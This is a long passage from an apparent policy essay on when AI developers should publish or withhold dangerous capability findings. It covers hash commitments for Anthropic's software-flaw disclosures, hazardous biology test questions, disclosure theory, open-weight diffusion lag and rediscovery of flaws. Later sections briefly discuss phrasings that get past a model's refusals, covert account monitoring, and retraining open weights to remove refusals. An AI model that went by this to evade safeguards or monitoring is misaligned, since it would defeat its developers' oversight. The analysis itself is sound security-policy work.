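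Leaving out a name does not always conceal the target. In a post, Carlini and colleagues described an unpatched flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps different customers' software apart on a shared computer. They gave the general type of flaw and said that the program was in production use and written in a language designed to prevent such errors. On the same day, NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, described a flaw of that type in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor. Anthropic's list of findings now includes the Firecracker flaw, which is probably the one in the post, although Anthropic has not confirmed this. The database entry already listed the repaired versions, so a correct guess would have done little harm. Had no repair been available, an attacker might have learned where to look from a few general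 remarks.

### What a hash proves

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that because they withheld the targets, readers could not verify many of their claims. As a partial solution, they printed 15 hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The one they used, SHA-3-224, produces 224 bits, usually written as 56 characters. For a hidden document *d*, they publish *h* = *H*(*d*) now and *d* later. Anyone can then apply *H* to the released document and check whether the result is *h*.

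The scheme depends on two properties. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document, so publishing *h* does not reveal the flaw. The authors also cannot feasibly produce a different document with the same hash, so they cannot improve their finding afterwards. The first property protects only documents that are hard to guess, such as a full technical report. If a document contained only the name of a program, a reader could hash the names of a thousand well-known programs and look for a match.

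Once researchers release the document, a matching hash proves that they had exactly that text when they published the hash. Until then, the hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the hidden files could be empty. A hash also cannot show that a flaw is serious or that a model found it without help.

It also cannot show that the finding was new. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's later list of findings and noticed several whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainer. Another firm had found one of these flaws, in the encryption library OpenSSL, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

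Evidence about what the documents contain has to come from people who have read them. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 6,009 as real, or about 94%. Anthropic engaged these firms, so they are not fully independent, but they reproduced each issue themselves, which makes their reviews better evidence than the hash of a document that has not been released.

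### Which commitments Anthropic has opened

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the party concerned. On 17 July 2026, all 15 hashes were still in the post. That did not by itself break the promise, because the deadline for a flaw reported on 7 April, the day of the post, would be 20 August.

Anthropic has meanwhile built a much larger ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November and uses a longer hash, SHA-3-512. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, an entry shows only the hash and a date. After the report goes out, it also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The project's name and the type of flaw are added when the disclosure period ends. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. The April figure of under 1% was instead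 a share of every potential flaw the model had found. The 629 patches are still less than 2% of the 37,966 candidates on the dashboard, though some of those candidates are presumably duplicates or false alarms.

Some ledger entries are now open, but readers can't use them to verify the April commitments. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* describes a flaw in the encryption library Botan that let an attacker forge a website's certificate. It fits the description of one of the three cryptography findings in the April post. The maintainer received the report on 27 March and released a patch on 6 April, and Anthropic published the record on 2 June. But the record has a new hash and does not include the April one, so a reader cannot treat it as opening the April commitment.

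The Botan record also shows why the date of a hash matters. It lists 28 March as the commitment date, but the hashed document contains a creation time of 14 May. Unless that timestamp is wrong, nobody could have computed the hash before 14 May, more than a month after the patch. Anthropic explains on the dashboard that commitment dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the hash. But a hash is independent evidence of possession only once outsiders can see it. The April hashes are stronger evidence because they appeared in a public post while most of the flaws behind them were still secret.

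Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) covers a flaw in wolfSSL, also an encryption library, that the maintainer patched in April. Anthropic published the finding in June but withheld the hashed document because it mentioned other findings that were not yet public. Readers therefore could not check the hash. The NRC faces a similar difficulty when a report on a repaired defect would expose similar defects at other plants.

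The rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) limit the company's ability to hide failures. Anthropic never removes a hash, and it marks withdrawn entries as such. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and the commitment date. A reader can count these entries but cannot tell whether the finding was mistaken, already known, or re-entered after an edit.

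### Chemical and biological findings

Using old flaws for public tests and hashes for new ones depends on having a stock of hazards that are no longer dangerous, which chemistry and biology mostly lack. A software tester can build a test from 898 patched flaws, but no vendor can patch a pathogen, so a question about how to produce one does not become safe with age.

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help an amateur get past the steps where attempts to grow a dangerous virus usually fail. An expert writes a question about each step and supplies the correct answer. Someone who obtained the answers would have a troubleshooting guide. Even the questions alone would help by drawing attention to the steps that cause trouble. In Bostrom's terms, the answers are a data hazard and the questions are an attention hazard. The test materials can therefore be more dangerous than anything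 else in the report, even though they name no facility and the model may have answered every question wrongly.

Scores are safer, but less so the more finely the developer divides them. A single percentage for a whole test shows roughly how capable the model is. From a table with a separate score for each step, a would-be attacker could learn which parts of the model's advice to trust. People who design safeguards could use the same table to decide where to concentrate them.

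The most specific findings also fall into two kinds. If a model discovers a gap in the checks that one supplier of synthetic DNA makes on its customers, that is a facility vulnerability, because the developer can tell the supplier privately and the supplier can close the gap. If the model proposes a workable way to make a virus spread more easily, the finding is just as specific and probably more dangerous, but there is no one to notify who could fix it. A developer who withholds both can expect to publish the gap in the supplier's checks eventually, but may never be able to publish the method for altering the virus.

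Existing guidance reflects some of these differences. The Frontier Model Forum's tier for private disclosure would presumably cover a set of hazardous test questions. STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological test reports, encourages developers to report more fully. But counting the criteria a report meets doesn't show whether an omission protects anyone. Leaving out a hazardous question may be prudent, but it is much harder to see whom a developer would protect by leaving out how many questions there were, who wrote them, or how experts scored on the same test.

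A developer could also publish a sample question that tests the same skill on a harmless organism. This would show readers the form and difficulty of the test, though they would have to trust that the sample was representative of the real questions.

Hashes would help less with secret biology tests than they do in software. A developer could publish a test's hash, which would stop the developer from quietly changing the questions after seeing the results. But releasing the questions might never be safe, in which case the public could never check them against the hash. A reviewer with access to the full test could make that check in private.

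"Capability finding" can refer to a success rate, a search method, a set of test questions or a browser vulnerability, and the comparison with a nuclear plant has to be assessed separately for each. Developers could make that easier by labelling redactions according to how specific the withheld finding is. If a company says it has withheld "a software flaw, until the maintainer repairs it", readers can expect publication. A company that withholds "test questions on virus production, with no planned release" is making a different claim, which needs a different defence. At present, though, a developer could describe both as text removed to prevent misuse.

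## Whether there is a weakness to repair

If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maintainer can patch it, but there is no similar repair when a model can answer a question about how to grow a virus. This difference affects when secrecy can end. It also affects whether secrecy protects anyone in the meantime, because the main security benefit of publishing a weakness is that somebody may fix it. The law professor Peter Swire, and later Shevlane and Dafoe, modeled when publication helps attackers more than defenders, and in both models much depends on whether a repair is possible.

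### Swire's model

Programmers like to say that there is "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain when each is right. He asked how much disclosure helps attackers, by showing them a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them. The answers give four cases:

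- Disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little. Swire calls this the Open Source paradigm, and it favours publication.
- Disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders little. This is the Military paradigm, which favours secrecy.
- Disclosure helps both a lot. This is the Information Sharing paradigm, where it makes sense to tell chosen defenders and nobody else.
- Disclosure helps neither much, because the information is already in the Public Domain.

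Much of computer security falls near the Open Source case, and Swire explains why with the example of a pit covered by leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it or watches a companion fall in will walk around it next time. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the model, uses three variables, which are how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can tell one another. A hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times from home and post the results online, while an army attacking a walled city has few attempts and loses people in each.

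A fourth variable is how much defenders can change the defence between attacks. If they fill in the old pits and dig new ones at random, a map of the old pits is useless and every attack is again like a first attack. Changing a password has the same effect and takes little effort. Swire suggested shipping software in many slightly different versions, so that an attack that works on one copy might fail on another, though he admitted that the variants could have their own bugs.

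Secrecy suits the nuclear alarm gap in nearly every respect. Few people try to break into a reactor, and anyone who fails probably won't get a second try. Swire also concluded that secrecy works best when someone can identify the defenders and order them to improve, as the NRC can, and that disclosure works best when the defenders are numerous and unknown, as software users are. Most of the people who would have to prepare for widely available AI capabilities are also unknown.

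Swire's draft also covers the case in which no repair exists. If defenders have patched every hole they can and one flaw remains, publishing it shows more attackers how to get in without suggesting any improvement. His example is the periods when the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent. Publication might slightly raise the chance of a fundamental breakthrough, but the defenders would suffer extra attacks while they waited for it.

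The model rates its variables only as "high" or "low", and the one for attackers' learning is particularly hard to judge. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* points out that a defender who sets it too low will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in a comment that this variable was often hard to estimate.

### Aitel's objection to physical comparisons

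Swire posted his 2004 paper to Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security researchers. Dave Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, called it "academic fluff" in his reply, *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004). He argued that analogies between the physical world and the world of information fail altogether. He wrote that you would know if somebody had stolen your chair today, and asked whether you would know if somebody had hacked you.

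In a later post, *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) responded to Swire's example of a program that freezes permanently when someone tampers with it. Swire had thought that an attacker with only one copy would be afraid to experiment. Aitel explained that a researcher has complete control of a program on his own machine and can reset it as often as he likes, so one copy is enough. He also complained that Swire used "attack" both for studying a program to find its flaws and for breaking into somebody's live system.

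In *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) replied that the two kinds of security often differ because of the number of attacks, how much attackers learn from them and how much attackers communicate, and that some physical situations share those features. Aitel was right about the frozen program, but his correction changes the value of one of Swire's variables, the number of attempts, and gives no reason to drop that variable.

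Aitel's distinction between studying a program and attacking a live system matters more for AI than his general objection does. He acknowledged that web applications were one of the few cases in which researchers look for flaws in a program they do not host. The same is true of a model that a company runs on its own servers, where the company can watch the attempts and change the model between them. An open-weight model is like the program on Aitel's machine, which he could always return to its starting state. A weakness may be repairable in the hosted model but not in the open-weight one, even if the two behave identically.

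Premise 2, that withholding an item keeps attackers from having it, is harder to check for AI findings than for facility vulnerabilities. A plant would probably notice someone testing its fence, but a developer has no reliable way to learn that a criminal group has made the same discovery with a model on the group's own computers. The developer may therefore keep withholding a finding that attackers already have.

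### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Swire was mainly concerned with weaknesses in systems that somebody owns and defends. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted a framework for scientific knowledge, which may have no owner and no obvious defender. They ask the following about any publication:

- Counterfactual possession: would people get the knowledge anyway?
- Capacity to absorb and apply it: would they read and understand it, and how much of what they need does it contain? A complete attack program needs little more, whereas a theoretical result may need years of work and expensive equipment. Defensive knowledge can also be turned to attack, as when the design of a detector shows how to avoid it.
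- Resources for finding solutions: how many more people or organisations would work on a defence because of the disclosure?
- Availability of solutions: could a superficial change remove the weakness, or does it lie in the fundamentals of the system? Can defenders detect the attack, and is detecting it enough? Or is the attack so powerful that it would overwhelm any defence?
- Cost of spreading a solution: can one party make the change centrally, or must a large population act, and how willing would people be to do so?

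The questions about possession and capacity apply to both attackers and defenders, while the others concern only the defence. Defenders may already have the technical insight or know about the danger. A warning adds nothing if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, but pointing to a weakness may be valuable if there are many hidden ones. A larger potential harm makes the decision to publish more important, but it doesn't determine whether publication is good or bad.

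Shevlane and Dafoe call the people of middling ability who gain most from publication the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in the zone depends on what is published. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, almost everyone able to use it gains from its publication. If the publication includes attack code that runs at the press of a button, the zone includes even "script kiddies", people who run attacks that others wrote. One AI publication can have several zones. The central idea helps skilled people who had not quite reached it, the code helps those with less skill, and the trained model helps those who could not afford to train one.

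AI models may also make other people's publications more dangerous. In 2001 Swire observed that a script kiddie following written instructions will often fail if step 23 does not work, because he cannot tell what went wrong. A model that explains the failure could help him past that step. Instructions that were fairly safe to publish when few readers could follow them may therefore become more dangerous as models get better at troubleshooting.

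### A software bug

For an ordinary bug, most of the factors favour disclosure once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch, because patches are usually cheap and easy to spread. Counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers would find the bug anyway, also favours disclosure. New bugs appear constantly, and Shevlane and Dafoe judge that finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

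Even so, disclosure has a drawback. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* finds that full disclosure of flaws made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets than more limited disclosure did. But advocates claim that one of the main benefits of disclosure is that vendors avoid flaws because they fear publicity, and a comparison of attacks on known flaws cannot measure that benefit.

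*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found that the total number of exploits grows roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. About half of the exploits in the first year would therefore come in the first three months, because √(1/4) = 1/2. If this pattern holds, giving the maintainer a few weeks' head start helps a lot, provided that users install the patch promptly.

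### The master-key lock

Many offices, dormitories and apartment blocks have locks that open with either the tenant's own key or a master key that opens every door. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, studied these locks as a codebreaker would. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), he warned that anyone with access to one lock and its key could make the master key with a metal file and fewer than ten blank keys. The method needed little skill and left no evidence.

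Many people already knew how to make a master key. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) described letters from angry locksmiths, most of whom told him both that everyone knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. Internet posts up to 15 years old explained how to make master keys. In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, Schneier (2003) mentions a thief who in 1994 made his own master key to a series of safe-deposit boxes and stole jewels worth $1.5 million. But publication could still help the many tenants who were able to file a key and had presumably never worked out the method.

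The factors concerning repair favour secrecy. Blaze conceded that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe use the case to show how burdensome a solution can be, because people would have to change locks by hand all over the world and the owners would lose a convenience they had paid for.

Blaze and the security writer Bruce Schneier nevertheless thought publication was right. Several lock designs resisted the attack, but they sold poorly, partly because customers did not know about the risk. Blaze said the trade had known about the weakness for over half a century without warning its customers, and Schneier said over a century.

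Customers could also protect themselves without a new lock. They could keep individual keys in a locked cabinet, or give each floor a separate master system so that one forged key opened fewer doors. To take any of these measures, they only needed somebody to tell them about the problem.

Blaze quietly circulated the details to locksmiths, the police and security specialists for some months, and went public after seeing evidence that the method was spreading among criminals. He and Schneier both wrote soon after the disclosure, too early to know whether burglaries with home-made master keys would rise, so the case does not prove that publishing the full method was better than publishing a warning. It still shows that the lack of a repair is weak evidence that none is possible when nobody is looking for one.

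The dispute was old. Blaze's *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* quotes a lock inventor from some 150 years earlier on well-meaning people who feared that discussing insecure locks openly would encourage dishonesty.

### A model that can help with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer's tests show that amateurs who use its model complete a difficult stage of growing a dangerous virus much more often than those who don't. The developer could publish only that result, or also the transcripts in which the model gave the useful advice. The factors lead to different conclusions about publishing the result and publishing the transcripts.

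Anyone with access to the model can ask it the same questions, so in one sense attackers already have the finding. But an amateur cannot tell good advice from confident nonsense, so an expert's judgement that the advice works gives an attacker new information, even if the advice itself was already available. The finding alone is far from enough to carry out an attack, which also requires materials, a laboratory and considerable practical skill. The transcripts would supply more of what an attacker lacks, and they would specifically help people who could follow instructions but not devise them.

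Defenders would gain less from the transcripts than software maintainers gain from a bug report. Shevlane and Dafoe observed in 2020 that some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against. If nobody can make a vaccine, detailed knowledge of how to produce the virus does little to help defenders. The prospect of an effective treatment within a reasonable time could weigh in favour of publication. Even then, the solution spreads slowly, because a vaccine needs factories, clinics and people willing to take it, whereas a maintainer can send a patch to a million phones overnight.

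The bare result contains no instructions, so it may be more useful to defenders than to attackers. Health agencies and suppliers of synthetic DNA probably already know in general terms that AI could help with biological weapons, but they may not know how large the effect is or whether it is growing. They need to know both to decide how much to spend and how soon.

### When no repair is available

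Premise 3 fails because there is no repair after which the developer could promise to publish. But the lack of a repair strengthens Premise 1, that publication would help attackers more than defenders, at least for the recipe. A developer can therefore be right to withhold the virus transcripts, even though it would be wrong to say it is doing the same thing as a plant that withholds a gap in its alarms.

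If the developer relies on Premise 1 alone, it needs a reason that will still hold in ten years, and someone to check whether it does. The lock trade had no such check. The party that keeps the secret should not be the only judge of whether a repair exists. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one, and either can lead an owner to keep quiet. Someone who sells master-keyed locks has a commercial reason to conclude that nothing can be done about them. An AI company that publishes the strength of a dangerous capability likewise gives customers and legislators a reason to ask awkward questions, whether or not publishing helps an attacker.

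The argument for withholding also weakens as the information becomes more general. Customers who learned that somebody could copy their master key could act on that without learning the method. Similarly, the lack of a vaccine is a reason to withhold instructions for making a virus, but hardly a reason to withhold the fact that a model can give such instructions. People who cannot remove a danger still benefit from knowing how likely it is, because they can avoid it or limit the damage.

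OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 borrowed the delay from software disclosure without having a patch. A software vendor uses the delay to write the patch, but it was much less clear what anyone was supposed to finish before OpenAI released the next version. Some people suggested warning society that more of what it read might be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this was much of a solution, since constant suspicion is tiring and can make people distrust true information as well.

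Detection was a more promising use of the time. A model that writes fake news can help recognise it, which was part of the case for publishing Grover. But when the Grover team discarded the articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the team trained the detector on many of them. Anyone with the detector could filter articles the same way before posting them, so the repair works better if its makers do not give it to everyone.

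Some critics thought the delay was pointless because GPT-2's text was hard to steer and would be of little use for propaganda. Later models began to remove that limitation by accepting a title or similar information along with the request. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to judge the family of models that will follow from their work rather than the weaknesses of the current one. If a developer publishes a finding because today's model is too limited to be dangerous, the finding may also apply to that model's successors.

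Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively judge that openness protects less in AI than in software, mainly because AI can exploit social habits that are hard to change. They add that the general benefits of sharing a technology might outweigh the harm even where publication helps attackers more than defenders.

### What defenders can repair

Several things could count as the weakness in an AI finding. The most familiar is a flaw in the software that a model attacks. Each flaw can be repaired in the usual way, but there are so many that by November 2026 maintainers had patched only about one in eight of those Anthropic had reported to them. Shevlane and Dafoe's assumption that a patch takes a matter of weeks dates from when people found most bugs, and it may not hold when a model can report thousands at once. Keeping each flaw secret for longer would be understandable, but rival models could be searching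 the same code.

Patching every flaw would not change the model's ability to find flaws, but a long patching campaign might leave fewer for it to find.

A flaw in a hosted model's safeguards more closely resembles the alarm gap. If a tester finds a way past the model's refusals, the developer can change the model or its filters centrally for every user at once. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the cost of spreading the solution is close to zero. On this account, the Frontier Model Forum's private tier for specific model vulnerabilities makes sense, as would coordinated disclosure with a deadline.

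It is less certain that the repair is complete. A developer may block one way of phrasing a request and leave many similar phrasings that still work, because the weakness lies in how the model learned to refuse. Shevlane and Dafoe raise this question when they discuss superficial changes and fundamentals. If other companies' models have similar weaknesses, publishing after one company's repair would expose the others, as an account of one plant's faulty sensor might expose other plants that bought the same sensor. That is a reason for the developer to warn its competitors before publishing, but not to hide the existence of the problem from the public.

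Swire's variables suggest that some safeguards benefit from secrecy more than others. A refusal is like Swire's pit, because the user sees it immediately, can easily rephrase the request, and can tell other people what worked. Hiding how refusals work will probably not protect them for long. Monitoring that flags suspicious accounts without telling the user is more like his hidden camera, which attackers can walk past many times without learning where it is. A developer has a fair security reason to withhold the details of such monitoring indefinitely, even when the monitoring has no defect. The right nuclear comparison here is to a plant's alarm layout, which the NRC protects whether or not it has a defect.

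The developer of an open-weight model can fix the next version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone who keeps an old copy can study its weaknesses in private indefinitely, so a repair would never make it safe to publish a secret way around the model's refusals. But keeping that bypass secret may do little good, because a skilled user with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. If such a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the repair has to be made outside the model.

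The remaining option is for society to prepare. A bank cannot stop its staff from trusting a familiar voice, but it can require them to call back on a known number before sending money. A government can stockpile medicines, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check their customers. None of these measures closes a specific gap all at once, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn that changes of this kind are expensive and slow to spread. Still, they can reduce the harm from an ability that nobody can remove and make a withheld finding safer to publish. A developer could therefore say what preparation it is waiting for, such as wider checks on DNA orders, and reconsider withholding the finding when that changes.

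Many of the people who must make these preparations, like the hospital equipment maker outside Anthropic's early-access group, do not yet know they need to. They need to know what the model can do, how reliably, and roughly how soon others will be able to use something similar, but they do not need instructions for reproducing it. If the developer withholds the general finding too, the people at risk will not prepare in the months before other models gain the same ability.

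## How soon others can reproduce a withheld capability

How long those people have to prepare depends on what has to spread. Knowledge that a capability exists can reach everyone in a day. The capability itself takes longer, because another developer has to build a model that has it. A particular result, such as one flaw in one browser, reaches outsiders only if it leaks or if someone else finds it independently, which is called rediscovery.

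Premise 2 of the argument for secrecy, that leaving an item out keeps it from attackers, can therefore hold for a flaw's location but fail for a model's success rate. A developer that finds a flaw in a file-compression program may keep its location secret for a while even if every rival has an equally good model, because the rivals may be searching other programs. The model's success rate stays secret only until someone with a similar model runs a similar test.

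One kind of spread also speeds up the others. When a developer announces that a model can find decades-old flaws, rivals have reason to think the work is worth funding, and a rival's finished model makes each hidden flaw easier to rediscover. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders tried to find out how much of the capability they already had. The N-th Country Experiment of the 1960s similarly tested whether physicists could design a nuclear weapon without secret documents.

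### Small models and isolated code

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports one such test by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. His team took two flaws Anthropic had described, one in the FreeBSD operating system and one in OpenBSD, and extracted the relevant code. They gave that code to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, in a single request with no tools.

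For FreeBSD, they also explained what the function did and which value came from the network. All eight models found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments a model processes).

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to see because it depends on comparing numbers so far apart that the arithmetic overflows. One of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the full chain of reasoning and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had made. Another open-weight model recovered part of the reasoning. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

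The score of eight out of eight is less impressive than it looks, because a model that reports a flaw in everything would get the same score. After Fort published the results, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort's team then ran six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b never reported a flaw in the repaired code. Three of the others reported one every time. In a program with 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model that wrongly flags half of the sound functions would raise about 5,000 false alarms, making the real flaw hard to find.

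The test also left out the search, and critics of such replications argue that finding the flawed code is most of the work. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, whereas AISLE knew which function to isolate because Anthropic had already published the flaw. Fort concedes that his experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting these flaws on their own, but he replies that a good system built around a model can narrow the search. AISLE says that its system, which has used a range of models since mid-2025, has found more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects. That record is better evidence than the isolated-code test that others already had much of the capability, although the system is proprietary and AISLE has an interest in showing that the system matters more than the model.

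Building attacks seems to have been harder to reproduce than finding flaws. Fort's team asked the models how to fit an attack into the small space that the FreeBSD flaw allowed. None of them found Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed alternatives, but nobody tested them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise judges that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting flaws, but that it is unclear how big an advance it was in finding them. A developer that withheld both abilities might therefore have found that outsiders already had much of the ability to find flaws but little of the ability to exploit them.

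### A search that started without the answer

Niels Provos, who committed the faulty OpenBSD code in November 1998, tried to replicate the finding. In a post for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, he describes a workflow in which one AI model directs several specialised agents and keeps a journal of what they have tried. An early version using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the old code but could not demonstrate it. Provos then switched to Opus 4.6 and, with some manual steering, got it to reproduce the crash on a running copy of OpenBSD.

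Provos, like AISLE, knew the answer before he started, so his later searches, in which he did not, are more informative. After improving the workflow, he ran it on a different, widely used library and replaced Anthropic's models with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The workflow found an unreported flaw that had been in the library for 18 years and built a test that confirmed the flaw's type. Provos judged its severity using a stronger model, Opus 4.7, and his own guidance. He has withheld the library's name while the maintainers work on the flaw, so for now readers have to trust him, as they had to trust Anthropic in April.

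GLM 5.1 needed more attempts at each step than the commercial models. It averaged 27 million tokens per investigation over five runs, against about 10 million for Opus or Sonnet, but its lower price kept the cost close to Sonnet's $30. A smaller model that Provos hoped to run on an ordinary workstation could not complete the workflow. He ran GLM 5.1 on Z.ai's servers, where the company could in principle watch for misuse, but anyone with enough hardware could run it privately.

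Both replications followed Anthropic's announcement, so neither shows what outsiders would have found without it. Anthropic had told Provos nothing about the 18-year-old flaw, but it had made a public claim that he set out to test. He also had decades of experience, which most attackers lack.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the excluded firms, even though the excluded firms could use Chinese models, including those from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Different disclosure rules, a stronger push from management, or the free use of the model that Anthropic gave its partners could explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that cheap models and a good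 workflow were not enough to match what the restricted model could do at scale in the spring of 2026.

### The diffusion lag

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in widely available models. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many kinds of test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, covers only cyber tasks. It reports that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, and that the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

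Newer figures do not suggest that the lag is narrowing further. An estimate dated 16 October in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months. In *SoK*, a November survey of the published evidence, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found a lag of about 8 months across twelve security benchmarks. They also dated when somebody first documented each ability on real software. By that measure, open-weight models took about 10 months to match the first systems that could find flaws without human intervention and be right most of the time, and nearly 14 months to match the first that could do so with an expert's accuracy.

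| Comparison | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Cyber tasks, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Twelve security benchmarks | Lbath and colleagues | About 8 months (range 5.4 to 10) |
| Finding real flaws unaided, with most reports correct | Lbath and colleagues | 9.9 months |
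| Finding real flaws unaided, with an expert's accuracy | Lbath and colleagues | 13.7 months |

The last two rows are upper bounds. A benchmark lag is the time between two models' releases, but the lag in a documented case also includes the time it takes someone to use the open model on real software and write up the results, and criminals do not publish theirs. The estimates also rest on a few early cases. Leaving out the earliest source at either end changes the 9.9-month figure to between 7.8 and 15.9 months.

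For Mythos Preview, the lag was near the short end of the range. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which GLM-5.3 developed complete attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference too small to tell the models apart. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier.

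By then, though, the best models had improved. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 and for Mythos 5, Anthropic's later model. On a test of finding known flaws, the two scored about the same, at 84.5% and 83.8%. On ExploitBench, where models develop attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. An American company can therefore keep its lead even as others reproduce everything it kept secret in the spring. Whether a withheld finding stays secret depends on how other models compare with the model it describes, rather than with the company's latest one. If a developer had concealed Mythos Preview's success rate in April, anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could have measured a very similar rate before the end of the year.

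If a lab that catches up also limits access at first, that does not add much time either. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Anyone can now download the model.

### Why the lag in biology may differ

Neither Epoch AI's four months nor AISI's four to seven can be used as an estimate for biological capabilities. Epoch AI's index averages over many kinds of task, and a model can be four months behind on average but level in one subject and a year behind in another. Epoch AI's cyber estimate differs from its general index. AISI tested only cyber tasks.

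Software is also unusually easy to practise on. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack program works, so a developer can have a model try a task thousands of times and reinforce what succeeds. Z.ai did roughly this, according to Axios, by having GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The same training would be far slower with laboratory experiments, which can take weeks and can fail because of a contaminated dish, so the lag might be longer in biology. But much of what an amateur would ask about growing a virus could be answered from textbooks and journals already in every developer's training data, and for those questions the lag might be close to zero.

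Someone with an open-weight model that can write software attacks can run those attacks from the same computer, whereas growing a virus also takes a laboratory. So even measuring the lag for biological capabilities would not be enough to work out how many months pass before more people can do harm.

A developer that withholds a biological finding could measure the lag itself by running its secret test on the best open-weight models, using its own machines, much as Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. It could then publish whether open models were far behind or had caught up without revealing any of the questions. That would give readers some basis for judging whether the secrecy still kept the capability from others.

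### When two people find the same flaw

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on few others finding it before it is fixed. In 2017 the RAND Corporation estimated that others independently find only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Lbath and colleagues still cite that figure to support coordinated disclosure's assumption that discoveries are rare. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), an economic model of programmes that pay for bug reports, cites another 2017 study of rediscovery, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and C. Morris. Both studies date from a time when people did most of the searching. The flaws RAND studied may also have been hard to find, since their owners had a reason to keep those that nobody else was likely to discover.

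AI could raise the rate at which people independently find the same flaw. Two human experts may have different habits and hunches, but two people who give the same model the same program and a similar instruction may well get the same answer. In April 2026, maintainers on a security mailing list discussed whether to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, supported the idea. His company was receiving reports of the same flaw from independent groups using language models before the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy, had ended.

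In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*), who works on Samba, software that lets different operating systems share files, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs are now reported more than once. He wrote that each invalid report had so far been invalid in a different way. This suggests that the duplicates come from real flaws that several searchers can find, not from models repeating the same mistakes.

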